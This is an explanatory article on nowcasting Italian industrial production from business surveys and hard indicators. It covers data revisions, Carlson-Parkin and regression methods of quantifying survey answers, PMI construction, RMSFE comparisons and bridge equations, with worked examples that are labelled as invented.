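# Nowcasting industrial production with business surveys, bridge equations and factor models

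## The index being forecast and the data available each month

Nowcasting means estimating an economic quantity for the current month, or the month just ended, before the statistical office publishes it. Industrial production is a natural target because the official index appears about six weeks after the month it describes, while firms' answers to business surveys are available by the last days of that month. Forecasters link the surveys to the index with a bridge equation, a regression of the official figure on indicators published earlier. When the surveys yield dozens of series, forecasters often condense them first into a few factors, each a series that summarises the movement many indicators share. How much these methods improve on plain extrapolation depends a good deal on the index itself.

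### What the index measures

The industrial production index tracks the volume of output in mining, manufacturing and energy supply, and excludes construction and services. Volume is output with price changes removed, so a factory that sells the same number of refrigerators at a higher price does not raise the index. According to *Industrial production (volume) index overview* (2023) by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, the index should in theory follow value added, which is an industry's output minus the inputs it buys. This avoids counting a car door at both the supplier and the car maker. Statistical offices can rarely collect value added every month, so they use proxies. Eurostat's *Production index* (2025) lists physical quantities, turnover corrected for prices, hours worked, and raw materials and energy used.

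Istat's *Produzione industriale* (2026), the monthly release of Italy's national statistical institute, describes a panel of about 4,600 firms that report some 7,800 production flows. Istat turns these into indices for 532 products and weights them by each sector's share of industrial value added. Manufacturing has about 90% of the weight, electricity and gas supply 9%, and mining 1%. Products counted in physical quantities make up 65% of the index and products measured by value 24%. The remaining 11% is based on hours worked, which Istat corrects for changes in productivity. The index directly includes power generation data from Terna, the grid operator, so an electricity series used to predict production partly overlaps with the index.

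Services outweigh industry in the European economy, but industry accounts for much of the variation in GDP growth from quarter to quarter. When the European Commission tested which sectors' confidence indicators helped to predict euro-area GDP, only those for industry and services did. Reuter (2015), in *Bridge Models for Now- and Short-term Forecasting Euro-area GDP Growth*, attributed industry's inclusion to the fact that it traditionally contributes most to the variation in GDP. Some services also depend on industrial customers, as Bruno and Lupi (2001) point out in *Forecasting Industrial Production and the Early Detection of Turning Points*. The industrial production index is monthly, whereas GDP is quarterly, so policymakers use the index to spot turning points early. Eurostat counts it among the principal indicators for steering economic and monetary policy in the euro area.

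### Why a single month is a poor guide

Istat's *Industrial production* for August 2025, published in October, reported output 2.4% below July's. ING's *A sharp fall in Italian production threatens our growth forecast* (2025) took the fall as a sign that the third-quarter improvement the bank had hoped for had not come, with the usual caveats about summer data. The September issue, published a month later, reported a 2.8% rise. The 12 analysts in a poll reported in Reuters' *Italy industry output jumps 2.8% m/m in September, well above expectations* (2025) had expected 1.5%. Neither monthly change was very informative. ING's *Italian industrial production rebounds strongly in September* (2025) attributed both to the August plant closures and preferred the average for July to September, which was 0.5% below the second quarter.

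Before seasonal adjustment, Italy's index was 61.7 in August 2025 and 100.2 in September (2021 = 100), according to Eurostat's *Industrial production down by 1.5% in the euro area*. August output is so low that a one-point difference in the index, from plants reopening a few days sooner or later than usual, is 1.6% of it, which is larger than most of the monthly changes forecasters try to predict. The monthly changes are also noisy in calmer periods. Eurostat's *Industrial production up by 0.2% in the euro area* (2026) reports changes for Italy of −0.2, −1.1, +0.7, −1.2 and +1.2% from May to September 2026, while the adjusted index fell only half a percent, from 94.6 in April to 94.1 in September.

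### Adjustments, revisions and growth rates

Istat adjusts the output factories report for calendar and seasonal effects to produce the headline figure. It first uses a regression to estimate and remove the effects of working days, leap years and Easter. It then splits the series into trend-cycle, seasonal and irregular components and removes the seasonal one. Calendar adjustment alone can change the sign of year-on-year growth. June 2026 had 21 working days, one more than June 2025. Raw output was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, but calendar-adjusted output was 0.6% lower. A forecaster has to know which version of the index an equation predicts and adjust indicators such as electricity use in the same way.

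Published figures also change. Istat labels each new month provisional and revises it a month later as more firms reply. Each new observation also changes the estimated seasonal pattern, and once a year, with the January figures, Istat revises the whole previous year using new weights. A vintage is the series as it stood on a given date. The August 2025 fall was 2.4% in the October vintage and 2.7% in the November one. When Eurostat published the January 2026 figures, the August fall was 2.2% and September's rise had been revised from 2.8% to 2.3%. The analysts who expected a 1.5% rise for September were therefore too low by 1.3 points against the first figure and by 0.8 against the later one. Many revisions are trivial, but Eurostat first put the euro area's fall in December 2025 at 1.4% and a month later at 0.5%.

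Monthly growth compares seasonally adjusted output with the month before, and annual growth compares calendar-adjusted output with the same month a year earlier. Annual growth is smoother and looks easier to predict because it is roughly the sum of the last twelve monthly changes, and when the last two months are missing, the other ten are already public. A forecaster who assumes zero growth in both missing months will still get much of the annual rate right, so an equation for annual growth can fit well while adding little information about those two months. An unusually weak August also affects the annual rate twice, lowering it that month and raising it twelve months later.

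### The release calendar

For September 2026 the data on Italian industry came out in this order:

- Around 30 September, the business surveys. Both main ones appear at the end of the month they cover. The European Commission published its November 2026 survey on 27 November, as trend's *Wirtschaftsstimmung in Eurozone trübt sich erneut ein* (2026) reported, and Istat's *Fiducia dei consumatori e delle imprese* (2026) followed on 30 November.
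- Within days, electricity use. In 2001 Bruno and Lupi described two rival monthly estimates of Italian production: one that the employers' confederation Confindustria drew from a survey, and one that the research centre IRS built on electricity consumption. IRS released a preliminary figure in the middle of the very month it covered and a final one at the start of the next.
- On 11 November, 42 days after the month's end, the production index for Italy, listed in Istat's *Industrial production* (2026).
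- On 16 November, after 47 days, Eurostat's index for the euro area.
- On 27 November, after 58 days, the figures in Istat's *Fatturato dell’industria e dei servizi* (2026) on industrial turnover, which is what firms invoiced.

Istat aims to publish the production index within 40 days. It took 37 days for June 2026 and 39 for August, compared with 45 at the time of Bruno and Lupi's study a quarter of a century earlier.

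A forecaster estimating November's production on 30 November 2026 has the surveys, but the last official production figure is September's. October's will not appear for about another ten days, so the forecaster has to get from September to November without it, and an error about October carries over into the estimated level for November. Bruno and Lupi describe a nowcast with a publication delay of this length as a forecast two steps ahead. Once October's figure arrives in December, the estimate for November needs only one step. Other series also have missing months at the end, which the bridge equation has to fill in as well.

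### Soft and hard indicators

A soft indicator is a series built from opinions, usually firms' answers to a business survey. A factory manager ticks "up", "stable" or "down" for recent output, orders or plans, and the statistical office publishes a balance, the percentage of "up" answers minus the percentage of "down" answers. A hard indicator measures a quantity, such as electricity consumed, tonnes carried by rail, lorry mileage or orders received.

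Surveys are available early and are revised little, since firms do not go back and alter their answers. When the Commission published November's economic sentiment indicator, which has a long-run average of 100, it lowered October's figure by only 0.4 points. But a firm that answers "down" does not report how far its output fell. Istat's composite index of business confidence dropped from 96.5 to 93.9 in November 2026, but output could have fallen by 0.2%, by 2%, or not at all, since the composite covers more than manufacturing. Many questions also look ahead over several months, which makes them better for following the business cycle than for estimating output in a given month. When Bruno and Lupi isolated the swings lasting two to eight years, Italian firms' production expectations ran about five months ahead of the industrial production index, with a correlation of 0.90 at that lead.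 Rail freight, a hard series, had a similar correlation (0.92) with a lead of only two months.

Hard data are precise but seldom cover all of industrial production. Electricity data come early, but factories differ enormously in how much power they need per unit of output, and total grid consumption also depends on the weather and on households. Turnover covers nearly all of industry but is published after the index itself, too late to help with the same month. It also measures value rather than volume, so it moves with prices. In September 2026 Italian industrial turnover was 5.6% higher than a year before, although production was 0.1% lower, and producer prices had risen 13.8%. Reuter writes that the Commission's forecasters faced the same trade-off for GDP and at first used only surveys, because activity data came out late and financial data correlated poorly with growth.

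### Keeping score

A nowcast is worth having only if it beats something cheap. The usual cheap rival, or benchmark, is an autoregression, which predicts the index from its own past and nothing else. With one lag it reads

gₜ = a + b·gₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where gₜ is monthly growth, a and b are numbers estimated from past data, and eₜ is the part the equation misses. For two steps the forecaster applies it twice. Suppose a is zero and b is −0.3, so that a rise tends to give back part of itself. September's growth of 1.2% then yields −0.36% for October, and −0.36 times −0.3 yields about 0.1% for November. Two steps out, this benchmark has nearly settled on the average growth rate. Bruno and Lupi used a richer relative, an ARIMA model, which also draws on past forecast errors, and corrected it for working days and outliers.

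Researchers compare a model with its benchmark by simulating past forecasts. They go back to some month, keep only the months of data a forecaster would have had, estimate both equations, forecast, record the errors, and repeat for the next month. In Reuter's example, a forecast dated 12 April 2008 may use production up to February and surveys up to March. Ideally the simulation would also use the figures as published at the time, but collecting these vintages is laborious. Most researchers instead cut off the current, revised series at the right date, which is why the exercise is called a pseudo out-of-sample test. This shortcut probably makes models that rely on heavily revised data look more accurate than they would have been, and it should help survey-based models least.

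The root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) combines the misses into one number, the square root of the average squared miss. A model's relative RMSFE is its RMSFE divided by the benchmark's, and a value below 1 means that the model did better. The outcomes below are Italy's monthly growth rates for July to September 2026, but the forecasts are invented.

| Month | Outcome | Model | Miss | Miss squared | Benchmark | Miss | Miss squared |
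|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| August | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| September | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The model's squared errors add up to 0.81, which gives an average of 0.27 and an RMSFE of 0.52 percentage points. The benchmark's add up to 2.25, which gives an average of 0.75 and an RMSFE of 0.87 percentage points. The relative RMSFE is 0.52 / 0.87 = 0.60, so the model's typical error is 40% smaller than the benchmark's. The relative RMSFE is easier to compare across studies than the RMSFE itself, which depends heavily on the test years. For example, all the Commission's GDP models had much larger errors in 2008 and 2009 than in the years after.

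Squaring gives large errors the most weight. If the model had forecast +0.4 for August instead of −0.6, its error would have been −1.6, its squared errors would have summed to 3.01, and its relative RMSFE would have been 1.16. That one month would have changed the model from clearly better than the benchmark to worse, which is why researchers with short samples test such ratios for statistical significance before relying on them.

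## Turning survey answers into monthly series

Firms answer surveys by ticking boxes, and someone has to turn those answers into one number a month before a forecaster can use them in an equation. Every method of doing this relies on assumptions about what firms mean by "up" and "down".

### The Commission's questions

The main survey of European industry is a common questionnaire that the European Commission introduced in 1962. National institutes such as Istat send it to about 38,000 firms in the EU every month, and some 30,000 reply. Most questions have only three possible answers so that managers can reply quickly, according to INSEE's *Monthly tendency survey in industry 2025* (2026), a description of the French part of the survey by France's statistical office. The main monthly questions appear in the European Commission's *The Joint Harmonised EU Programme of Business and Consumer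 Surveys* (2023):

| Subject | Period or moment | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Past 3 months | Increased, unchanged, decreased |
| Total order books | Now | More than sufficient, sufficient, not sufficient |
| Export order books | Now | More than sufficient, sufficient, not sufficient |
| Stocks of finished products | Now | Too large, adequate, too small |
| Production | Next 3 months | Increase, unchanged, decrease |
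| Selling prices | Next 3 months | Increase, unchanged, decrease |
| Employment | Next 3 months | Increase, unchanged, decrease |

Firms fill in the survey during the first two or three weeks of the month. A manager who replies on 10 November has seen only a third of November, so even the answer about recent production is partly a guess about the month being nowcast.

Each institute calculates the percentage of firms that chose each answer. Some institutes give large firms more weight when calculating these percentages, and all of them then weight industries by importance, for instance by value added. If 25% of firms report higher production, 55% the same and 20% lower, the balance is 25 − 20 = 5, on a scale from −100 to +100. The Commission then adjusts the balances for seasonal effects, because the answers often follow a seasonal pattern even though institutes usually ask firms to disregard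 the season.

The Commission's industrial confidence indicator is the average of the balances for order books, expected production and stocks, with the sign of stocks reversed because high stocks of unsold goods suggest weaker output ahead. If expected production has the balance of 5 from the example, order books stand at −14 and stocks at +6, the indicator is (5 − 14 − 6) / 3 = −5. The Commission picked these questions because their average moves closely with a reference series such as the annual growth of industrial production. The indicator leaves out export orders and recent production, which is the only monthly question about past output. Someone who wants to estimate last month's output may therefore do better with the separate balances. Factor methods can combine many of them into one series.

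### The purchasing managers' index

Financial markets follow the purchasing managers' index (PMI) more closely, which S&P Global compiles for the euro area and the Institute for Supply Management (ISM) for the United States. The euro-area manufacturing PMI reached 53.0 in November 2026, its highest in 54 months (ActionForex, *Eurozone PMI Manufacturing Hits 54-Month High as Germany Surges and France Slumps*, 2026).

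The PMI is built from diffusion indices. A diffusion index is the percentage of "up" answers plus half the percentage of "same" answers, so the example gives 25 + 27.5 = 52.5. Since the three percentages add up to 100, the diffusion index always equals 50 plus half the balance. The two measures therefore contain the same information, and a diffusion index of 50 corresponds to a balance of zero.

The two surveys differ mainly in their questions. In *Is the PMI a reliable indicator for nowcasting euro area real GDP?*, de Bondt and Saiz (2024) explain that PMI respondents compare this month's volume of output with the previous month's, whereas the Commission asks about a three-month period. In principle, that makes the PMI output index the better match for monthly growth in production.

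The headline PMI is a weighted average of five diffusion indices. According to S&P Global, the weights are 30% for new orders, 25% for output, 20% for employment, 15% for suppliers' delivery times and 10% for stocks of purchases, so three-quarters of the weight is on indices other than output. If new orders are at 54, output at 52.5, employment at 48, delivery times at 56 and stocks at 49, the headline is 52.2. Theodore Torda of the US Department of Commerce originally chose the weights to make the index a better early signal of GDP, not of industrial production.

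Slower deliveries raise the index because they are taken as a sign that suppliers are busy. But suppliers also fall behind when a port closes or parts run short, and then the headline index rises while factories produce less. IHS Markit, which compiled the index before S&P Global, described a period in which supply delays kept output from growing as fast as new orders. S&P Global publishes only the headline index for free and sells the rest by subscription, while the Commission publishes its balances and the percentages for each answer for free.

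### From percentages to a growth rate

A survey balance of 5 could correspond to growth of 0.1% or 1%. The best-known method for converting survey answers into a growth rate comes from a 1975 article by John Carlson and Michael Parkin. Mitchell, Mouratidis and Weale derive this method and its alternatives in their 2004 report for the Commission, *The impact of survey aggregation methods on the quality of business survey*.

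Assume that firms' growth rates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely firms spread around the mean. A firm ticks "up" if its output grew by at least λ per cent, "down" if it fell by at least λ, and "same" if the change was smaller than that. Write U for the share of firms answering "up", D for the share answering "down", and Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Then

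D = Φ((−λ − μ)/σ)  and  1 − U = Φ((λ − μ)/σ)

These are two equations in two unknowns, once λ has a value. Let a be the point below which a share D of the standard normal distribution lies, and b the point below which a share 1 − U lies. The equations become −λ − μ = aσ and λ − μ = bσ. Subtracting the first from the second gives σ, and adding them gives μ:

σ = 2λ/(b − a)  and  μ = −λ(a + b)/(b − a)

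In the example D is 0.20, so a = −0.842, and 1 − U is 0.75, so b = 0.674. With a "no change" band of plus or minus 1%, σ = 2/1.516 = 1.32 and μ = 0.167/1.516 = 0.11. The same answers that gave a balance of 5 now imply that output grew by about 0.11% on average, with a spread of about 1.32%. (Mitchell and colleagues print the formula for μ without its minus sign, which would turn the rise into a fall.)

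The largest change that firms ignore when they answer, λ, is not observed. If it is 2%, the same answers imply growth of 0.22% and a spread of 2.64%. Carlson and Parkin set λ so that the estimates and the official growth rates have the same average over the sample. If a country's output has been flat for years, this means dividing one number near zero by another, so the estimate of λ can be erratic. This matters less if the series is then used in a regression, because λ only scales the whole series and the regression coefficient adjusts for it.

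The normal distribution is assumed for convenience. With a uniform distribution instead, in which every growth rate within a range is equally likely, mean growth is q(U − D), where q is half the width of the range. The balance is therefore proportional to mean growth only if q is constant. Since q equals λ divided by the share of "same" answers, the balance is a reliable measure of growth only as long as that share is stable. The table varies this share while holding the balance at 5 and the band at 1%.

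| Up / same / down (%) | Balance | Diffusion index | Growth, normal (%) | Growth, uniform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 55 / 20 | 5 | 52.5 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 45 / 15 / 40 | 5 | 52.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 5 / 95 / 0 | 5 | 52.5 | No sensible answer | 0.05 |

Carlson-Parkin estimates depend heavily on the share of "same" answers and little on which of the two distributions is used. The method should therefore add the most information beyond the balance in turbulent periods, when few firms report no change. In quiet years, its estimates and the balance will tend to move together.

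The last row shows the zero-response problem. When no firm answers "down", a is minus infinity. As D approaches zero, the formula's estimate of mean growth approaches λ and its estimate of the spread approaches zero, whatever share of firms answered "up". Having no "down" answers is rare in a national total but can easily happen in a small industry with a dozen respondents. Mueller, Wirz and Sydow (2007) proposed a fix and a modified version of the method after studying Swiss data in which the same firms gave both numerical and categorical answers.

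Carlson and Parkin also assumed that the band was symmetric, identical for every firm and constant over time. A steelworks whose output swings by 5% in an ordinary month surely has a wider band than a dairy does. If managers grow used to volatility and widen their band, the method will show growth moving towards zero even if actual growth has not changed. Cunningham showed in the Bank of England article *Quantifying survey data* that the most widely used conversion often gives biased results.

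### Estimating the size of "up" and "down"

The regression approach, which goes back to Oskar Anderson in the 1950s and which Hashem Pesaran developed in the 1980s, does without the bell curve and the band. Suppose that firms answering "up" grew by α per cent on average and firms answering "down" shrank by β per cent. Total growth is then

xₜ = αUₜ − βDₜ + ξₜ

where ξₜ is an error, and past official data supply the estimates of α and β. If α came out at 2 and β at 2.2, the example would give 2 × 0.25 − 2.2 × 0.20 = 0.06% growth. The balance is the special case in which α and β are equal. In practice researchers add a constant, in case the errors do not average zero.

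This approach fails when the typical rise or fall changes size. In a deep recession, firms that answer "down" may be losing 15% of their output instead of 2%, and a β estimated in calm years will badly understate the slump. The method also needs a long enough overlap between the survey and official data, as does every version of Carlson-Parkin that estimates λ.

Cunningham, Richard Smith and Martin Weale later reversed the regression. They treated the revised official figure as reliable and the survey shares as noisy, so they regressed transformed shares on official growth and then solved for growth. This avoids the bias from using a badly measured explanatory variable. However, solving for growth means dividing by the estimated slope. Where the survey has little to do with output, the slope is close to zero, so the implied growth rates become volatile.

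Mitchell and colleagues compared these methods on the question about recent production, using individual firms' replies from Germany, Portugal, Sweden and the UK. Their target was manufacturing growth over three months. They also tried a firm-by-firm method that replaces each firm's "up" with the average official growth rate in the periods when that firm answered "up", does the same for its other answers, and averages across firms. The ranges in the last column depend on how many replies a firm needed to be included.

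| | Regression | Carlson-Parkin | Reverse regression | Firm by firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation within the sample** | | | | |
| Germany | 0.412 | 0.416 | 0.412 | 0.685–0.782 |
| Portugal | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.475–0.754 |
| Sweden | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.635–0.740 |
| UK | 0.567 | 0.586 | 0.603 | 0.666–0.921 |
| **RMSFE out of sample** | | | | |
| Germany | 4.13 | 4.01 | 4.04 | 3.53–4.01 |
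| Portugal | 9.38 | 9.25 | 9.23 | 10.48–13.02 |
| Sweden | 6.49 | 6.49 | 6.40 | 6.79–7.07 |
| UK | 4.26 | 3.90 | 3.85 | 2.42–4.14 |

Outside the UK, the three methods that start from the national percentages have forecast errors within 3% of each other, which is a strong argument for using the easiest. The country matters far more than the method. Portuguese firms' answers, for example, had almost no correlation with output. Seasonally adjusting the answers, which Mitchell and colleagues chose not to do, would probably have raised all these correlations.

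The firm-by-firm method fits the official data very closely within the sample, but much of this is overfitting. If each firm replied only once, each in a different month, the method would reproduce the official data perfectly but have no predictive power. Out of sample, it helped in Germany and the UK but did worse than the simple methods in Portugal and Sweden. Most forecasters cannot use it because statistical offices such as Istat do not publish individual replies.

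### Choices that change the forecast

If the conversion method matters so little, other decisions deserve more of a forecaster's time, such as whether to use the level of a balance or its change since last month. The production questions concern growth, so the level of those balances should move with output growth. Managers judge order books against what is normal. A factory whose orders have been "not sufficient" for a year is probably producing little, but its output is not necessarily still falling. For orders and stocks, the change in the balance is therefore a more natural match for output growth, although monthly changes are noisier. The statistical objection to levels, that they may drift over time, is weak. Crosilla, Leproux and colleagues (2009), in *Factor based Composite Indicators for the Italian Economy*, found that most Italian balances are stationary, meaning that they fluctuate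 around a stable average.

It also matters which past month firms have in mind. Suppose they answer the question about the past three months literally, and the November balance measures growth over that period perfectly. That growth is roughly the sum of the monthly rates for September, October and November. On 30 November the forecaster already knows September's rate, and so can work out the total for October and November but not how it divides between them.

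Managers asked about the past three months may not stick to that period. Mitchell and colleagues report from earlier work that the balance for recent production correlated most strongly with quarterly growth at a lag of two or three quarters. One explanation is that many managers compare output with a year ago, which is also the easiest way to allow for seasonal variation. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. If output collapsed last winter and has risen slowly since the summer, a manager looking back three months ticks "up" and one looking back a year ticks "down".

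If the survey balance tracks annual growth, its change from October to November reflects monthly growth in November minus monthly growth in November a year earlier, because the annual rate adds the first and drops the second. An equation for monthly growth should then include both the change in the balance and the monthly growth rate from twelve months earlier. If it included only the level of the balance, the survey would appear to predict the part of annual growth that is already published. Mitchell and colleagues chose three-month growth as their target for the same reason.

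The remaining choice is whether to keep the "up" and "down" shares apart. Kowalewski (2011), in *Sum of positive and negative responses as a supplement of balance*, suggests reporting their sum next to their difference, so the example becomes a balance of 5 and a sum of 45. The original percentages can be recovered from these two numbers. Crosilla and colleagues tried adding the share of "same" answers to the balances, which is equivalent, but the indicator that best tracked Italian GDP growth used balances alone. In a short sample, an extra series is worth including only if the gain justifies estimating another coefficient.

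### Two Italian surveys compared

Italy has two business surveys with similar questions, so comparing them can show how much survey design matters. *Business confidence indicators across (similar) surveys* (Cesaroni and Monteforte, 2023, in Istat's statistical journal) compares Istat's monthly manufacturing survey with the Bank of Italy's quarterly Survey on Inflation and Growth Expectations. Istat surveys about 4,100 industrial firms with more than 5 employees, while the Bank of Italy's industrial sample has 410 firms, all with more than 50 employees.

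That gap in sample size has a large effect on sampling error. If each answer in the running example is scored as +100, 0 or −100, the standard deviation across firms is 67 points. In a simple random sample, the balance would then have a sampling error of about 1 point with 4,100 firms and 3.3 points with 410. Based on sample size alone, Istat's balance should be much more precise.

Cesaroni and Monteforte used two questions from the Istat and Bank of Italy surveys. The question about employment over the next three months is worded almost identically in both. The questions about the general economic situation differ: Istat asks about the next three months and tells managers to leave their own firm out of it, while the Bank of Italy asks how the situation compares with three months ago. Because the Bank of Italy's survey is quarterly, they kept only the Istat figure for the month of each Bank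 of Italy survey. Their data run from late 2004 to early 2017.

The Bank of Italy's balance on the economic situation had the longer lead, although its question is backward-looking. Its correlation with annual growth in industrial production was highest two quarters ahead (0.70), while Istat's was highest one quarter ahead (0.69). The same-quarter correlation is the one that matters for a nowcast, and there Istat's was higher, at 0.62 against 0.46. Cesaroni and Monteforte suspect that managers do not separate the present from the near future very sharply, and that the Bank of Italy's respondents draw on what they know about their own business.

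To make forecasts, they paired each balance with its target in a vector autoregression, a model in which each variable depends on past values of both. They estimated it on data up to the end of 2012, re-estimated it as each new quarter came in, and forecast annual growth one to four quarters ahead. They give the test period as 16 quarters in one place and as 14 to 19 quarters, depending on the horizon, in another. The errors below are in percentage points and come from forecasts that use Istat's seasonally adjusted balances.

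| Quarters ahead | Production, Bank of Italy | Production, Istat | Employment, Bank of Italy | Employment, Istat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 2.91 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 4.39 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 2.76 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 3.43 |

Cesaroni and Monteforte found that the smaller survey was slightly more accurate for production at horizons of up to three quarters. However, only one of the eight production comparisons was significant at the 5% level in the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether two sets of forecast errors differ by more than chance would explain. For employment, the Bank of Italy's lead was often significant, especially over Istat's unadjusted data. They suggest that small firms add noise because large firms put more effort into planning. The employment results need some caution, because most of the errors are larger than those for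 production even though employment usually moves much less than output.

Cesaroni and Monteforte also ran the production forecasts with the "up" share alone and the "down" share alone. The "down" share was more closely correlated with production one quarter ahead in Istat's data (−0.72, against 0.47 for "up"). A single share had a larger error than the unadjusted balance from the same survey in 15 of 16 comparisons, although they conclude that either share predicts about as well as the balance. They did not test a model with both shares, which the regression approach would call for.

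They recommend using both surveys, based on an encompassing test, which checks whether one forecast already contains everything useful in another. For production, they rejected that hypothesis at the 5% level in 15 of 16 cases, so each survey seems to hold something that the other lacks. They left averaging the two forecasts and measuring the error to future research. They also don't report the error of a model without surveys, so their results rank the two surveys but don't show how much either one improves on a forecast from the index's own past.

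## Writing the bridge equation

A forecaster puts past production, hard data and a survey into one bridge equation to find out what the survey adds to the other two. Each coefficient then measures the effect of one series with the others held constant.

### From quarterly GDP to monthly production

Forecasters first wrote bridge equations for GDP, which is quarterly, using indicators that are monthly. Schumacher (2014), in *MIDAS and bridge equations*, lists applications going back to 1996 and names the European Central Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank of England among the users. The forecaster regresses GDP growth on its own previous value and on a quarterly version of each indicator. For the monthly growth rate of industrial production, the quarterly version is

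(x₃ + 2x₂ + 3x₁ + 2x₀ + x₋₁)/3

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the growth rates in the quarter's three months, and x₀ and x₋₁ are those in the two months before. Growth in the quarter's first month counts three times because it raises output in all three months. If the forecaster has April's figure but not those for May and June, a small auxiliary equation predicts the missing two, and the formula then combines all of them.

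When the target is industrial production, both sides of the equation are monthly, so it needs no conversion to quarterly data and bridges only the publication delay. Ten years of data provide 120 observations instead of 40, but each is noisier. A strike or a long weekend that hardly affects a quarter can dominate a month, so calendar corrections matter much more.

### The equation

A typical equation for monthly production is

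gₜ = a + b·gₜ₋₁ + c·xₜ + d·sₜ + f·Δoₜ + eₜ

The growth rates gₜ and gₜ₋₁, the constant a and the error eₜ mean the same as in the autoregressive benchmark. The hard indicator xₜ is the growth of electricity consumption, corrected for weather and the calendar. The survey balance for recent production, sₜ, enters as a level, and the order-book balance enters as its change since the previous month, Δoₜ. The coefficients are again estimated from past data. Some forecasters replace the survey balances with factors drawn from many survey series.

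The table works through a nowcast for November 2026. September's growth of 1.2% is Istat's figure, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Term | Coefficient | October value | Effect on growth | November value | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| Production growth, month before | −0.30 | 1.2 | −0.36 | −0.51 | 0.15 |
| Electricity growth | 0.40 | −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
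| Balance, recent production | 0.02 | −5 | −0.10 | −4 | −0.08 |
| Change in order-book balance | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| **Estimated growth (%)** | | | **−0.51** | | **0.59** |

November's estimate depends on October's. Starting from September's index of 94.1, the two growth rates imply 93.6 for October and 94.2 for November. If October's growth turns out to be one percentage point higher than estimated, the estimate of November's growth falls by 0.3 points, because b is −0.3, but the estimated level for November rises by about 0.7%.

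### Preparing the series

A regression of one trending series on another can fit well even if the two are unrelated, so forecasters usually work with growth rates. Bruno and Lupi used annual growth for all their series, partly because analysts follow the annual rate. Their tests suggested that this transformation removed more seasonal variation than necessary, which can distort a model's dynamics. However, they found no clear evidence that a finer treatment of seasonality produces better forecasts.

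Bruno and Lupi also transformed the balance of production expectations, B, into log((100 + B)/(100 − B)), because a balance cannot go beyond ±100 and a linear equation has no such limits. A balance of 5 becomes 0.10 and a balance of 50 becomes 1.10. The transformation is nearly linear in the usual range, so it matters only when almost all firms give the same answer.

Working days are a bigger problem. Bruno and Lupi (2003), in *Forecasting Euro-Area Industrial Production Using (Mostly) Business Surveys Data*, estimated a bridge equation from Italy's raw index to the calendar-adjusted one. Adjusted annual growth was about equal to raw growth minus 0.81 times the growth in working days, so one extra day in a month of 20 takes about 4 percentage points off the raw rate. June 2026 had one extra day, and the equation turns its raw growth of 2.4% into about −1.6%, while Istat's adjusted figure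 was −0.6%. A forecaster who reused this coefficient, which is more than twenty years old, would start with an error of about one percentage point.

The number of working days in a month doesn't capture every effect of the calendar on output. Bruno and Lupi (2001) found that the previous month's working days also affected output, probably because factories make up for lost production. They added a variable for August and December that equals 1 when production expectations are positive and −1 when they are negative, because Italian firms commonly extend their holidays when demand is weak and shorten them when it is strong.

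### Choosing indicators and lags

Economic reasoning can narrow the list of indicators before any statistical analysis. Bruno and Lupi chose rail freight because Italian trains mostly carried raw materials and intermediate goods to factories. But such reasoning can still sound plausible after it stops being true, for instance if firms move their freight to lorries.

In general-to-specific selection, the forecaster estimates an equation with every plausible indicator and lag, removes the least significant term, and repeats this until all the remaining terms are significant. At each stage, the forecaster also tests whether the errors still look random and whether the removed terms are jointly insignificant. Bruno and Lupi (2003) started with 62 coefficients in each of their equations for France and Germany, estimated on 105 months of data, and ended with 18. The test of whether removing the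 other 44 lost information had a p-value of 0.83, so there was no evidence that they were needed. Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez automated the procedure, and Hans-Martin Krolzig and David Hendry improved it. Barhoumi, Darné and Pluyaud (2012), in *Monthly GDP forecasting using bridge models*, used it to choose hard and soft indicators for each component of French GDP, and their model beat the benchmarks.

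The main danger is that some indicators will pass a significance test by chance. If 40 useless series are tested at the 5% level, about two will look significant. Including them will improve the fit to past data but make forecasts worse. A careful forecaster therefore checks that the remaining coefficients have sensible signs. If better order books appear to reduce output, the coefficient is probably distorted by another indicator that moves with order books. A simulated forecast also has to repeat the selection using only the data available at the time, because choosing indicators on the full sample uses information from the future.

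Selecting indicators can still improve forecasts. *Forecasting Monthly Industrial Production in Real-Time* (Bulligan, Golinelli and Parigi, 2010) compared twelve models for Italy, using up to 110 indicators. Models with selected indicators always beat those that used only past production, and they improved on factor models by up to 30–40% at short horizons.

Choosing lags involves the same trade-off between fit and the number of coefficients. Bruno and Lupi's model for Italy kept lags of one to five, nine, twelve and thirteen months. The last two capture the effect of an unusual month on the annual growth rate a year later, when that month becomes the base for comparison. The nine-month lag has no such explanation and could have been selected by chance.

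Ordinary least squares then estimates the coefficients. Because it minimises squared errors, a few extreme months can determine them. If the estimation sample includes spring 2020, those months need special treatment, or the coefficients will mostly reflect the lockdown.

### Filling the ragged edge

Indicators come out on different dates, so the last rows of the data table have gaps, a pattern forecasters call the ragged edge. They usually fill each gap with an auxiliary equation that predicts the missing value from the indicator's own past. Suppose November's electricity figure were missing from the example, and past data showed that electricity growth tends to reverse 40% of the previous month's change. The auxiliary equation would then use October's −0.5% to predict +0.2% for November instead of the true 0.8%, and the nowcast would drop from 0.59% to 0.35%.

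An auxiliary equation cannot predict a sudden slump, so this method works worst when the forecaster needs it most. The coefficient of 0.4 is also too large to apply to a predicted electricity figure, because the forecaster estimated it on actual data, which contain more information.

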